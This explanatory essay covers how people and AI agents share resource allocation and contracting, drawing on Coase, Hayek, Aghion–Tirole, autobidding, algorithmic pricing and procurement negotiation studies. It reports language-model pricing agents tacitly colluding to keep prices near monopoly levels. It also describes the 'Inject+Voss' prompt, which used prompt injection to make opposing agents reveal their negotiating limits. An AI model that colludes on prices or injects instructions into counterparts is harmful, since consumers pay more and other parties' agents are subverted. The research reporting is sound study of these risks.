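# Human roles in allocating resources and making contracts in economies of AI agents

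## What it takes to coordinate an economy, and where people come in

Coordinating an economy means fitting together what many people make, buy, sell and want. In a market economy, buyers and sellers do this without a central office by looking for one another, comparing prices, bargaining and signing contracts, while managers inside firms assign staff, money and machines. Until recently people did nearly all of this themselves, with help from software, but AI agents can now do parts of it. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending an offer or making a payment. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, treats such agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact directly. How much of the work stays with people depends partly on what their time costs and partly on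 who has the right to decide.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A shopper who sends an assistant to buy a grill is a principal, and so is the shop that responds with a sales agent. Delegation means giving an agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes decision authority as a continuum between people and software. An agent may only collect quotes, or it may recommend one or place the order itself.

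### Three functions in one purchase

Suppose a firm of forty people makes biscuit tins. Its supplier of tinplate, the tin-coated steel used for the tins, is closing, and the purchasing manager has to find another supplier.

Part of her job is resource allocation, which means deciding who gets which money, goods, labour or computing power. She does this when she splits next year's order between two mills, and again if tinplate runs short and she has to choose which customers get their tins on time. Another part is contracting, which covers finding mills, asking for quotes, bargaining, writing down the terms and later checking that deliveries match them. Both depend on goal-setting, which means choosing what to pursue.

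Final ends are easy to confuse with targets. The owner's final ends, which she wants for their own sake, may include a decent living and keeping the factory in the town where her staff live. A target, such as cutting the cost of tinplate by 5 percent, is worth hitting only as far as it serves those ends. An agent can set its own targets, such as getting eight quotes by Friday, without changing the ends. But meeting a target can also work against the end behind it. The cheapest mill may have a single old rolling line, and one breakdown could shut the factory for a month. An agent that signed with that mill would meet its cost target but leave the owner worse off.

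### Why coordination costs anything

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the economic problem of a society is mainly a problem of knowledge. No one person knows every fact about resources, techniques and wants. If someone did, they could work out the best use of the resources by logic. Instead, one person knows of a half-empty ship and another of an idle machine, and much of what they know is lost when officials combine it into statistics.

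Prices get around this. Hayek used the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. A biscuit-tin maker then orders a thinner coating or moves one product to cardboard, without learning which of the two happened or where. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications. But prices don't determine what the biscuit-tin maker wants. Hayek wrote of using resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and that knowledge affects prices only when someone acts on it by buying or declining to buy.

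In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why, if prices direct resources so well, there are firms, in which a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. His answer was that using prices also has a cost. Someone has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and they include the cost of checking that the other side keeps its word. A firm replaces many such contracts with a few. On Coase's account, it grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as making it on the market or leaving it to another firm. For example, the tin maker prints its own lids because agreeing the colours with an outside printer for every small batch would take longer than the printing.

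### What contracts and instructions leave open

Coase also observed that an employment contract sets only the limits within which an employee agrees to follow directions, because the employer does not yet know what she will need done. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory on gaps of this kind. A contract is incomplete if it has no rule for some situation that may arise, and most contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee and describe every situation. Grossman and Hart divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract assigns, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether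 to print it.

The publisher and printer can still make a deal, and in the model they always do, but the owner of the press gets more from it. A publisher who expects this may spend less beforehand on anything that is useful only with that printer. The tin maker has the same reason to spend less on stamping dies cut to fit one mill's sheet.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply the idea to software. The instruction "Find us a tinplate supplier at least 5 percent cheaper" is an incomplete contract too, because it doesn't mention a three-year lock-in, a mill with a bad safety record or a mill that the firm's main competitor owns. A human purchasing clerk fills such gaps from shared norms or by asking someone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the reasons people pick up through socialisation and conversation have to be made explicit to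 an agent in advance. If Grossman and Hart are right about why contracts have gaps, this can only partly be done. In Coase's firm, the employer fills the gaps later, once she knows what she needs, whereas an AI agent working overnight fills them itself on the spot, unless its instructions make it stop and ask.

### The right to decide, and the deciding

So the manager may keep a right to decide that she seldom uses. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. She can have the first without the second when she knows less than the person who makes the proposal. She can overrule him, but if she knows little about the options and her interests overlap enough with his, she does best to approve his proposal, because her own choice would probably be worse.

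Their model makes this exact. Let B be the value to the principal of the project she would choose if she knew all the options, and p the chance that she learns enough to choose it. Let q be the chance that the agent learns enough to propose his own favourite, and a, a number between 0 and 1, the share of B that his favourite brings her on average. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect

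pB + (1 − p)qaB − the cost of her own attention.

Suppose the best mill is worth $100,000 a year to the tin maker. The agent has a mill to propose 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9), and its proposals bring 60 percent of the best value on average (a = 0.6). The manager studies the market closely enough to choose for herself 10 percent of the time (p = 0.1). Her own choices then contribute $10,000 to the expected value, and the agent's contribute $48,600. She signs every contract, but in 81 percent of cases she accepts the agent's proposal without choosing for herself.

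In the same model, the manager gains less from looking as agents improve. Before subtracting the cost of her attention, one more percentage point of p is worth (1 − qa)B/100 to her, which is $460 here but only $145 when a is 0.95. A sensible manager therefore looks less, and the agent gains real authority while her formal authority stays the same. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency also increase the agent's real authority, and a person in charge of many fast agents is likely to face both.

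One part of Aghion and Tirole's model applies poorly to AI agents. In the model, principals sometimes give up the formal right to decide as well, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can, at least in principle, build AI agents that do not shirk. A principal could then keep the formal right without reducing the agent's effort, so many firms would probably keep it and few would use it much. The value of a would also fall below 1 for a different reason. In the model, the reason is the subordinate's private benefits, such as perks or a better career. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act in ways their users would not want.

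Under a middle course that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can cancel the deal afterwards at a cost. If cancelling a tinplate order costs $20,000, the manager will let stand any mistake that would lose less than that. Requiring her approval first does not guarantee her control either. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final signature. For example, a manager who picks from a shortlist of three mills does not see the forty that the agent dropped.

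### The argument that cheap agents take over

Shahidi and colleagues give the economic case for expecting agents to do much of this work. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Much of the cost of using a market is the time of the people who learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance.
2. AI agents can potentially do these tasks at very low marginal cost, that is, at very little expense for each further search or round of bargaining.
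3. People hand a task to an agent when it decides better than they would, or about as well (or even somewhat worse) for far less effort.
4. So the tasks pass to agents, and the people move toward judgment, oversight and relationships.

Shahidi and colleagues use "singularity" in their title to mean a dramatic fall in transaction costs, and they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests contracts that agents negotiate among themselves, describes such a fall as something economists have speculated about.

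Human time accounts for much of transaction costs, but not all. Once the tin maker has cut dies to fit one mill's sheet, the mill can press for a higher price, and faster bargaining doesn't weaken the mill's position. The claim about marginal cost looks safer. An agent is limited by computing power rather than hours, so it can bargain with dozens of mills at once and start months early. But the recipient still has to process each message, however easy it was to send. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of AI-written job application letters, which can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. Economists call it congestion when so many offers or applications arrive that nobody can consider them properly. Congestion is one reason Shahidi and colleagues want new market rules.

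The argument also doesn't settle whether agents will coordinate in markets or inside firms. Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing a firm, so the telephone makes firms smaller only if it lowers the first more than the second. *The Headless Firm* (2026) expects AI to shrink firms, though unevenly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can write down local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and can process more of it in one place. They therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. That would undercut Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, at least where it rests on knowledge of circumstances. Depending on which prediction is right, the tin maker's manager might end up with agents of her own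 or lose her job to an agent at head office.

Whether delegation saves money depends on the manager's time and the risk of a worse contract, as well as the agent's running costs. Suppose the manager's time costs $60 an hour and she would need 50 hours to find a mill herself, for a total of $3,000. If she delegates, the agent uses $30 of computing, and she spends 5 hours briefing it ($300) and 10 hours checking the result ($600). There is also a 2 percent chance that the agent's contract costs the firm $40,000 more than hers would have (an expected loss of $800). The total is $1,730, so she delegates. Free computing would save only another $30. If the checking took 35 hours, the total would be $3,230 and she would do better to find the mill herself.

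The briefing is short only if the agent can readily learn what she wants. Economists use the term preference elicitation for finding out what a person wants, and how much, so that an agent can act on it. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent selling a house needs to know little more than how the owner trades price against speed, while an agent buying one needs to know the buyer's preferences about commute, schools, layout, style and many other things. Elicitation can fail because the principal cannot put her wants into words, or because the agent misreads what she says. The harm can also spread beyond one buyer. Hadfield and Koh point out that if agents' mistakes lean the same way, such as toward one marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want and so fail as the communication system Hayek described. In a large market, independent mistakes that average out to zero would not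 have this effect.

Verification, which means checking an agent's work or deal against what its principal wanted, is harder than reading the contract. The contract lists the price and delivery dates, but to know whether the agent passed over a better mill, the manager would have to repeat much of the search. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that approval risks becoming ceremonial when people have no real chance to inspect the evidence and override the decision.

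Somebody has to lose the $40,000 if the contract turns out badly. A mandate is a recorded permission for an agent to buy or agree to certain things within set limits. It at least ties the agent's act to a principal, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines authorisation in these terms. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) warns that a firm may have to defend what an AI system produced for it while another company holds the evidence. Hadfield and Koh consider making a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does, but note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. Aghion and Tirole reported a growing view among legal specialists that liability should take account of real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries would bear more liability than one with many. Applied to AI agents, that view would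 make a principal who runs a thousand agents less liable for each one than a principal who runs three.

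## Software that bids for advertising and sets prices

Companies delegated resource allocation to software well before language models could bargain. Bidding software sets the offer for an ad slot each time someone runs a search, and pricing software sets the current price of a litre of petrol. Both are now common enough for researchers to study what happens when nearly everyone in a market delegates these decisions.

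### Bidding toward a target return

Online platforms usually auction ad slots one at a time. Advertisers used to enter a bid for each group of keywords. With autobidding, the advertiser states a goal and some limits, and a bidding agent sets a bid for each search, as described in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey from Google (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024). The oldest agents take a daily budget and a list of keywords and try to get as many clicks as possible. Later ones take a target, such as a maximum average cost per sale or a minimum average return on each dollar spent. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) notes that most major ad platforms have such tools built in, and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls autobidding the prevalent way to manage campaigns.

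Suppose a shoe shop wants as much in sales as its ads can bring, provided that it gets at least $4 of sales for each dollar it spends. Let v be the sales the shop can expect from a slot, p the slot's price and T the target return, here 4. The agent has to choose slots so as to

maximise V = the sum of v over the slots it buys, subject to V ≥ T × (the sum of p over the same slots).

Buying a slot adds v to the total. It also changes the slack in the constraint by v − Tp, which is positive for a cheap slot and negative for a dear one. Let m, the multiplier on the constraint, be the extra sales the agent could get with one more unit of slack. A slot is then worth buying if

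v + m(v − Tp) ≥ 0, which is the same as p ≤ v(1 + m)/(mT).

In a truthful auction, such as one in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, an agent's own bid does not affect the price it pays. So the agent can simply bid the most that the slot is worth to it,

b = v(1 + m)/(mT),

and it will win the slots worth buying and lose the rest. With T = 4 and m = 1, it bids v/2.

A shop that wants four dollars in sales for every dollar it spends on advertising can bid more than v/T on a slot, because the target applies to the average across slots. Suppose three slots are each worth $8 in sales, and the highest rival bids are $1, $3 and $5. The agent bids $4 on each, wins the first two and pays the rival bids, so it spends $4 for $16 in sales and meets the target exactly. If it had bid v/T, or $2, it would have won only the first slot.

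The shop may not have wanted the $3 slot, though. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the shoes, the slot's $8 of sales brings in $2.40, a loss of 60 cents. The agent met its target but reduced the shop's profit from $1.40 to $0.80. Aggarwal and colleagues also describe agents that maximise value minus payments, which would avoid this, but advertisers can find it hard to supply the values in money that such agents use.

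The agent does not know m or v in advance. It estimates m from past data and corrects it as it goes, bidding lower when spending runs ahead of plan. Machine-learning models, increasingly the platform's own, predict the clicks and sales that make up v. The formula also depends on the auction being truthful. In 2019 Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid there is no longer a fixed multiple of v.

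The advertiser's role has stayed small. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), as in older models, the advertiser sets a target return and the agent chooses the bids. The advertiser can change the target or the budget, and can compare total spending with total sales. Checking a single bid is much harder, because the bid depends on a prediction and a multiplier that the platform computes. Some of the research that Aggarwal and colleagues survey treats the platform's auction and bidding algorithm as a black box, which the advertiser can learn about only through repeated use.

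### When every bidder is automated

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta asked in 2019 how well such a market allocates slots if every advertiser uses an agent of this kind. They measured this by liquid welfare, which is roughly the most that a fully informed seller could collect from the advertisers given their budgets and targets. They proved that in second-price auctions, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum possible liquid welfare. An equilibrium here is a state in which no agent can do better by scaling its bids up or down.

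A small example shows how the other half can be lost. A florist and a garage each want at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. Slot A is worth $100 to the florist and nothing to the garage, while slot B is worth $1 to the florist and $100 to the garage. The best allocation gives slot A to the florist and slot B to the garage, for a total value of $200. But the florist gets slot A free, because nobody else wants it. Since the two slots together are worth $101 to the florist, its agent can bid $101 for slot B. It wins and pays the garage's bid of $100. The florist now has $101 of value for $100, which meets its target, and the garage can't win slot B back without paying more than the slot is worth to it. The total value is then $101 instead of $200.

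A platform that knows roughly what slots are worth can reduce the loss. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) proves that if the auctioneer adds to each bid a boost of c times the advertiser's value, the guarantee rises from one half to (c + 1)/(c + 2), or two thirds when c = 1. In the example, a boost of that size would prevent the florist from winning slot B.

The guarantee of one half covers the worst case, and a typical market may do much better. It also doesn't require the agents' bids to settle. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, two bidding agents can end up in either of two stable states depending on where they start, and three can cycle indefinitely. Later work in their survey obtained the same bound for agents that keep adjusting their bids by certain standard methods, whether or not the bids converge. But the survey reports no fixed bound for some other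 auction formats with several slots per page.

Liquid welfare is a poor measure of how well advertisers do. When every advertiser spends as much as its target or budget allows, the platform's revenue equals the liquid welfare. An agent with the simple goal above has no reason to spend less than these limits allow, so the target is the advertiser's main protection. If the shoe shop raises T from 4 to 5, the most it can pay per dollar of sales falls from 25 cents to 20.

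### How pricing programs learn to keep prices up

By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to a finding cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The paper itself examines whether pricing programs could learn to collude without being instructed to and without communicating.

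They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation (the prices that all firms charged recently) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × the best estimate in the new situation).

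Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on later profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to test its effect.

Because the rows of its table record past prices, a program can learn to react to a rival's price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reuses the same market, and its numbers show how this reaction can make a price cut unprofitable. Two firms each have a unit cost of 1. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price, and each earns about 22 per round. A monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to about 1.66, the paper's demand formula implies that the firm making the cut earns about 41, a gain of 7. But if the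 rival's program responds with low prices and both firms earn 22 in the next round, the firm that cut its price earns 12 less than it would have at 1.92. Once its program's table reflects this loss, the program stops cutting the price.

Calvano and colleagues found this pattern consistently. The programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. After a price cut, they charged low prices for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old level. With three or four firms, prices were lower, but substantial collusion remained.

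The punishments are important evidence because high prices alone don't show collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programs with no memory, which could not punish anyone, kept prices even higher than programs with memory. Those programs may have failed to learn which prices were most profitable. Hadfield and Koh attribute a related objection to Abada and Lambin, that programs collude because they explore too little and that forcing them to explore pushes prices back toward the competitive level. If so, the people who write the software have some control over whether it colludes.

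The other difficulty is how long the programs take to learn. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although they began to raise prices much sooner. At one price a day, 100,000 rounds would take about 274 years. A seller could train a program in simulation instead, but it would then face real rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones.

### German petrol stations

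*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and some stations bought it. The researchers had detailed price data because of Germany's price-disclosure rules, but they had to infer from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

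Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of adoption using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, as an indicator of whether headquarters was supporting the software. Margins, the difference between price and cost, rose by about 15 percent.

Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitors, so better forecasting of demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none did. Adopters in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, which resembles the punishments in the simulations, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

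A 40 percent rise in the margin is much smaller as a share of the price. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the rise is 4 cents, or about 3 percent of the price.

The study doesn't establish how the software did this, and the data don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, so a shared supplier might explain part of the effect. The result also relies on the assumption that headquarters did not change anything else that raised margins at the same time. Even so, the effect depended on every local station adopting the software, which is hard to explain without some effect on competition.

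### Language models as price-setters

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with language models, which need no long training in the market. In their main experiment, two agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being software. The agents could not exchange messages.

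The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. In the first, they added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged bolder experiments and noted that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were substantially higher with the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. Agents given either version always said yes when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the difference in prices was not due to a difference in knowledge.

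To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset past runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much, so what the agents wrote about price wars did affect what they charged. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, agents given the profit text cut theirs by only about 1 cent in the next round, or about 2 cents if the lower price lasted. That fits a pattern of punishment but seems too little to deter anyone by itself, so the agents' expectation of a price war may have mattered more than any war they experienced.

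In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the profit text with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits were a little over 40 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The effect persisted in more capable models. It also occurs in other kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models divided product markets among themselves without communicating.

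It is uncertain how much of this would happen outside the laboratory. The main experiments had two sellers, fixed costs and no new entrants, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple market leaves out many complications. The results held when demand shifted randomly and when products differed in quality. When an agent with the profit text faced one with the undercutting text, both still priced above the competitive level, but the undercutting agent earned more. A firm that wants to beat its rival therefore has a reason to choose instructions that make its agent compete harder. However, real firms may be able to communicate in ways the experiment did not allow, which could push prices up.

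### The law, and what was left to people

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between competitors, but not high prices as such. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would therefore not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the software learns to keep prices high.

US federal enforcement has focused on software through which competitors share information. In November 2025 the Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Glad, the department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, described the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. RealPage may use rental data only if it is at least twelve months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement does not ban the software or algorithmic pricing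 in general.

Courts disagree about what plaintiffs must show. In December 2024 a court in Seattle let a case against Yardi, another supplier of software to landlords, go ahead on the theory that such price-fixing could be illegal "per se", without any analysis of its effect on the market. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotels, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* quotes the department's position in a 2025 case that the per se rule can cover competitors' joint use of a common algorithm even if they don't always use it in the same way.

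Criminal liability for algorithmic pricing remains largely untested. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* says the US Department of Justice has yet to bring a criminal case over an algorithmic pricing tool. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* mentions a 2015 case that involved pricing algorithms and ended in a plea deal, though its facts were quite different.

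Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms before use, or prohibit particular pricing rules in the code. Prohibiting rules suits older programs better than language models. The instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiment contained no collusive rule to prohibit, and a merchant who asked GPT-4 whether it would collude would probably have received the answer no.

The merchant still chooses the software and writes its instructions, and commercial tools often let sellers set a minimum and maximum price. According to Clark and Ershov, developers of petrol-pricing software say that a large majority of buyers let it run without human intervention. Station owners thus kept formal authority over prices but mostly left real authority to the software. An advertiser who sets a target return for bidding software is in much the same position.

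According to Glad, liability also stays with people. He said that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, regardless of who wrote the code, and that engineers, data scientists and product managers could be held personally liable along with executives. But this applies only where competitors have made an agreement that can be prosecuted. If two station owners choose their software separately and share no data, they may both earn higher margins without breaking the law, and the drivers who pay them have little legal recourse.

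## Supplier talks and contests in which agents negotiate on written instructions

Bidding and pricing software chooses one number at a time, but software that negotiates supply contracts has to trade several terms against one another and respond to the supplier's counteroffers. Large companies first tried negotiating software on contracts that their buyers had no time to negotiate.

Suppose a retailer buys $73,000 of trolley repairs a year from a small workshop and pays each invoice after 20 days. The retailer's buyers let an AI agent negotiate only two terms, the price and the payment period. They tell it to ask for a 3 percent discount and 45 days to pay, to settle for no less than 1 percent and 30 days, and to offer a longer contract in return if it has to. The agent writes to the workshop's owner, who answers in a chat window. If they agree on terms within those limits, the agent closes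 the deal or sends it to a buyer for approval. If the owner wants to change any other term, such as who pays for accidents, a buyer takes over.

Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, describes a similar process in *Capture savings*. Its agents contact hundreds of small suppliers at once, make each a proposal based on that supplier's circumstances, and settle within limits that the customer sets. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists the safeguards usually used with such agents: approval rules, databases for checking costs, procedures for referring a case to a person, and human sign-off.

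### Walmart's pilot

Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article on Walmart's three-month pilot of Pactum's software. Five buyers took part, along with staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. They chose goods and services that Walmart does not resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services, and suppliers whose standard contracts were often not negotiated. Walmart invited 100 suppliers, and the pilot included 89.

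Walmart's chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20 percent, and took 11 days on average. The company saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. When it widened the programme, 68 percent of suppliers agreed.

A saving of 1.5 percent on a $10,000 contract is $150, which pays for two and a half hours of a buyer's time at $60 an hour. That is why nobody had negotiated many of these contracts, so the chatbot took over little work from people. The lack of earlier negotiations also makes the result hard to judge, because the pilot had no comparison group of human buyers, who might have obtained more than 1.5 percent if Walmart had paid for their time.

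The published figures measure Walmart's gains, not the suppliers'. In the trolley example, moving from 20 to 35 days lets the retailer keep another $3,000 of the workshop's money. This saves the retailer $150 a year if it borrows at 5 percent, but costs the workshop $360 a year if it borrows at 12 percent. The change leaves the two worse off overall unless the workshop gets something else it values enough, such as the longer contract. The *Harvard Business Review* article reported that each side gained something it valued.

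Suppliers seem to have liked the chatbot. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that about 75 percent preferred it to a human negotiator, and Pactum gives 82 percent for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. But a supplier can prefer a chatbot and still get worse terms from it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, suppliers that don't yet have a buyer's business often suspect that automated negotiation is just a way to press the current supplier for a lower price. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business-school case on the pilots at Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, mentions difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

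### How much authority firms grant

By June 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI agents for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses them to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, the same two terms as in the pilot. Figures for the whole market come mostly from vendors. One vendor, Pactum, reports more than 50 large companies as customers, $55 billion of spending on its platform, and more than 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell alone. The $55 billion may include contracts that no agent negotiated.

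Firms differ in how much they let software decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a utility company whose software finds contracts that are due for renewal and drafts the new ones, but does not send them. At Maersk, an agent bargains over price and a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart's agents settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, and the chipmaker AMD lets software mark up non-disclosure agreements by itself. So far, people are least involved where contracts are routine and a bad one does little harm.

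Revilla and Saenz stress that the company is responsible for the software's errors and advise firms to specify who reviews and corrects them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that the deals are binding but that companies' rules on agents' authority still lag behind. Individuals may be more cautious than firms. In an experiment with 243 people, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that participants preferred an AI adviser, although groups gained most when they could use a delegate that acted for them.

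An agent's need for someone to approve its deals depends partly on how often it agrees to bad ones. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents without the usual safeguards, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6 percent, and the strongest models in none.

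A program can catch a loss-making contract by comparing the price with the cost, so catching this error does not require a human signature. However, Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas. An agent in a real firm may have an outdated cost figure, or may not know, as a human buyer might, that the cheap trolley workshop is about to lose its best mechanic.

### A tournament of written instructions

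In the Walmart pilot, a person negotiated for the supplier. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations with agents on both sides. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write the agents' instructions (prompts), then ran 180,098 negotiations. (Liang and Xu give slightly higher counts for the 2026 version of the paper, 286 people and 182,812 negotiations.) All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions.

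Participants first practised with agents that haggled over a used lamp, then saw how their instructions performed in a negotiation they had not prepared for, over a table. For the final round, they had to write a single prompt that would work in any role. Each agent then faced every other agent twice, bargaining over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In the chair negotiation, one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and job negotiations each covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the value each agent claimed, the total value the two sides created, the impression the agent left on its counterpart, and the number of messages it needed.

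Another model then rated each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own needs. Warm agents reached more deals and did better on average. In the cases with several issues, though, warm agents that reached a deal earned fewer points than cold agents that did. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal, but lost part of this advantage through failed talks.

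An agent can score higher on average despite getting worse terms if it closes more deals. In the rental and job cases, an agent that failed to reach a deal received 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 percent of its deals at 1,800 points each, and a cold one closes 70 percent at 2,000. Including failed negotiations, the warm agent averages 1,670 points and the cold one 1,550.

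Participants chose their own style, so those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The agents also had no memory of earlier deals. Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. A workshop that sells most of its repairs to one retailer is in that position.

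Two of the most successful prompts worked in very different ways. The overall winner instructed its agent to work out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before making any offer, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Human negotiators are ordinarily given the same advice but often lack the time to follow it. The other prompt, called "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which is writing a message that the other side's model will treat as an instruction. Its agent got opposing agents to reveal what they would accept, then questioned any offer that was worse. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts rated it in the bottom 12 percent.

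A human buyer would recognize a request to reveal her negotiating limit as a ploy, but an agent may comply unless its developer or the author of its prompt has guarded against such requests. A company that lets an agent negotiate therefore has to anticipate attacks on the agent as well as decide what terms it wants.

### One car, one goal and hundreds of playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested more directly how much results depend on who writes the prompt. Each participant wrote one playbook for an agent buying a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry, and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same information and the same goal of getting as much of the surplus as possible. They could test their playbooks as often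 as they liked before submitting them.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, puts the number of participants at 299 and says that the agents had up to 12 rounds to agree. Another 304 people negotiated over the same car with each other.

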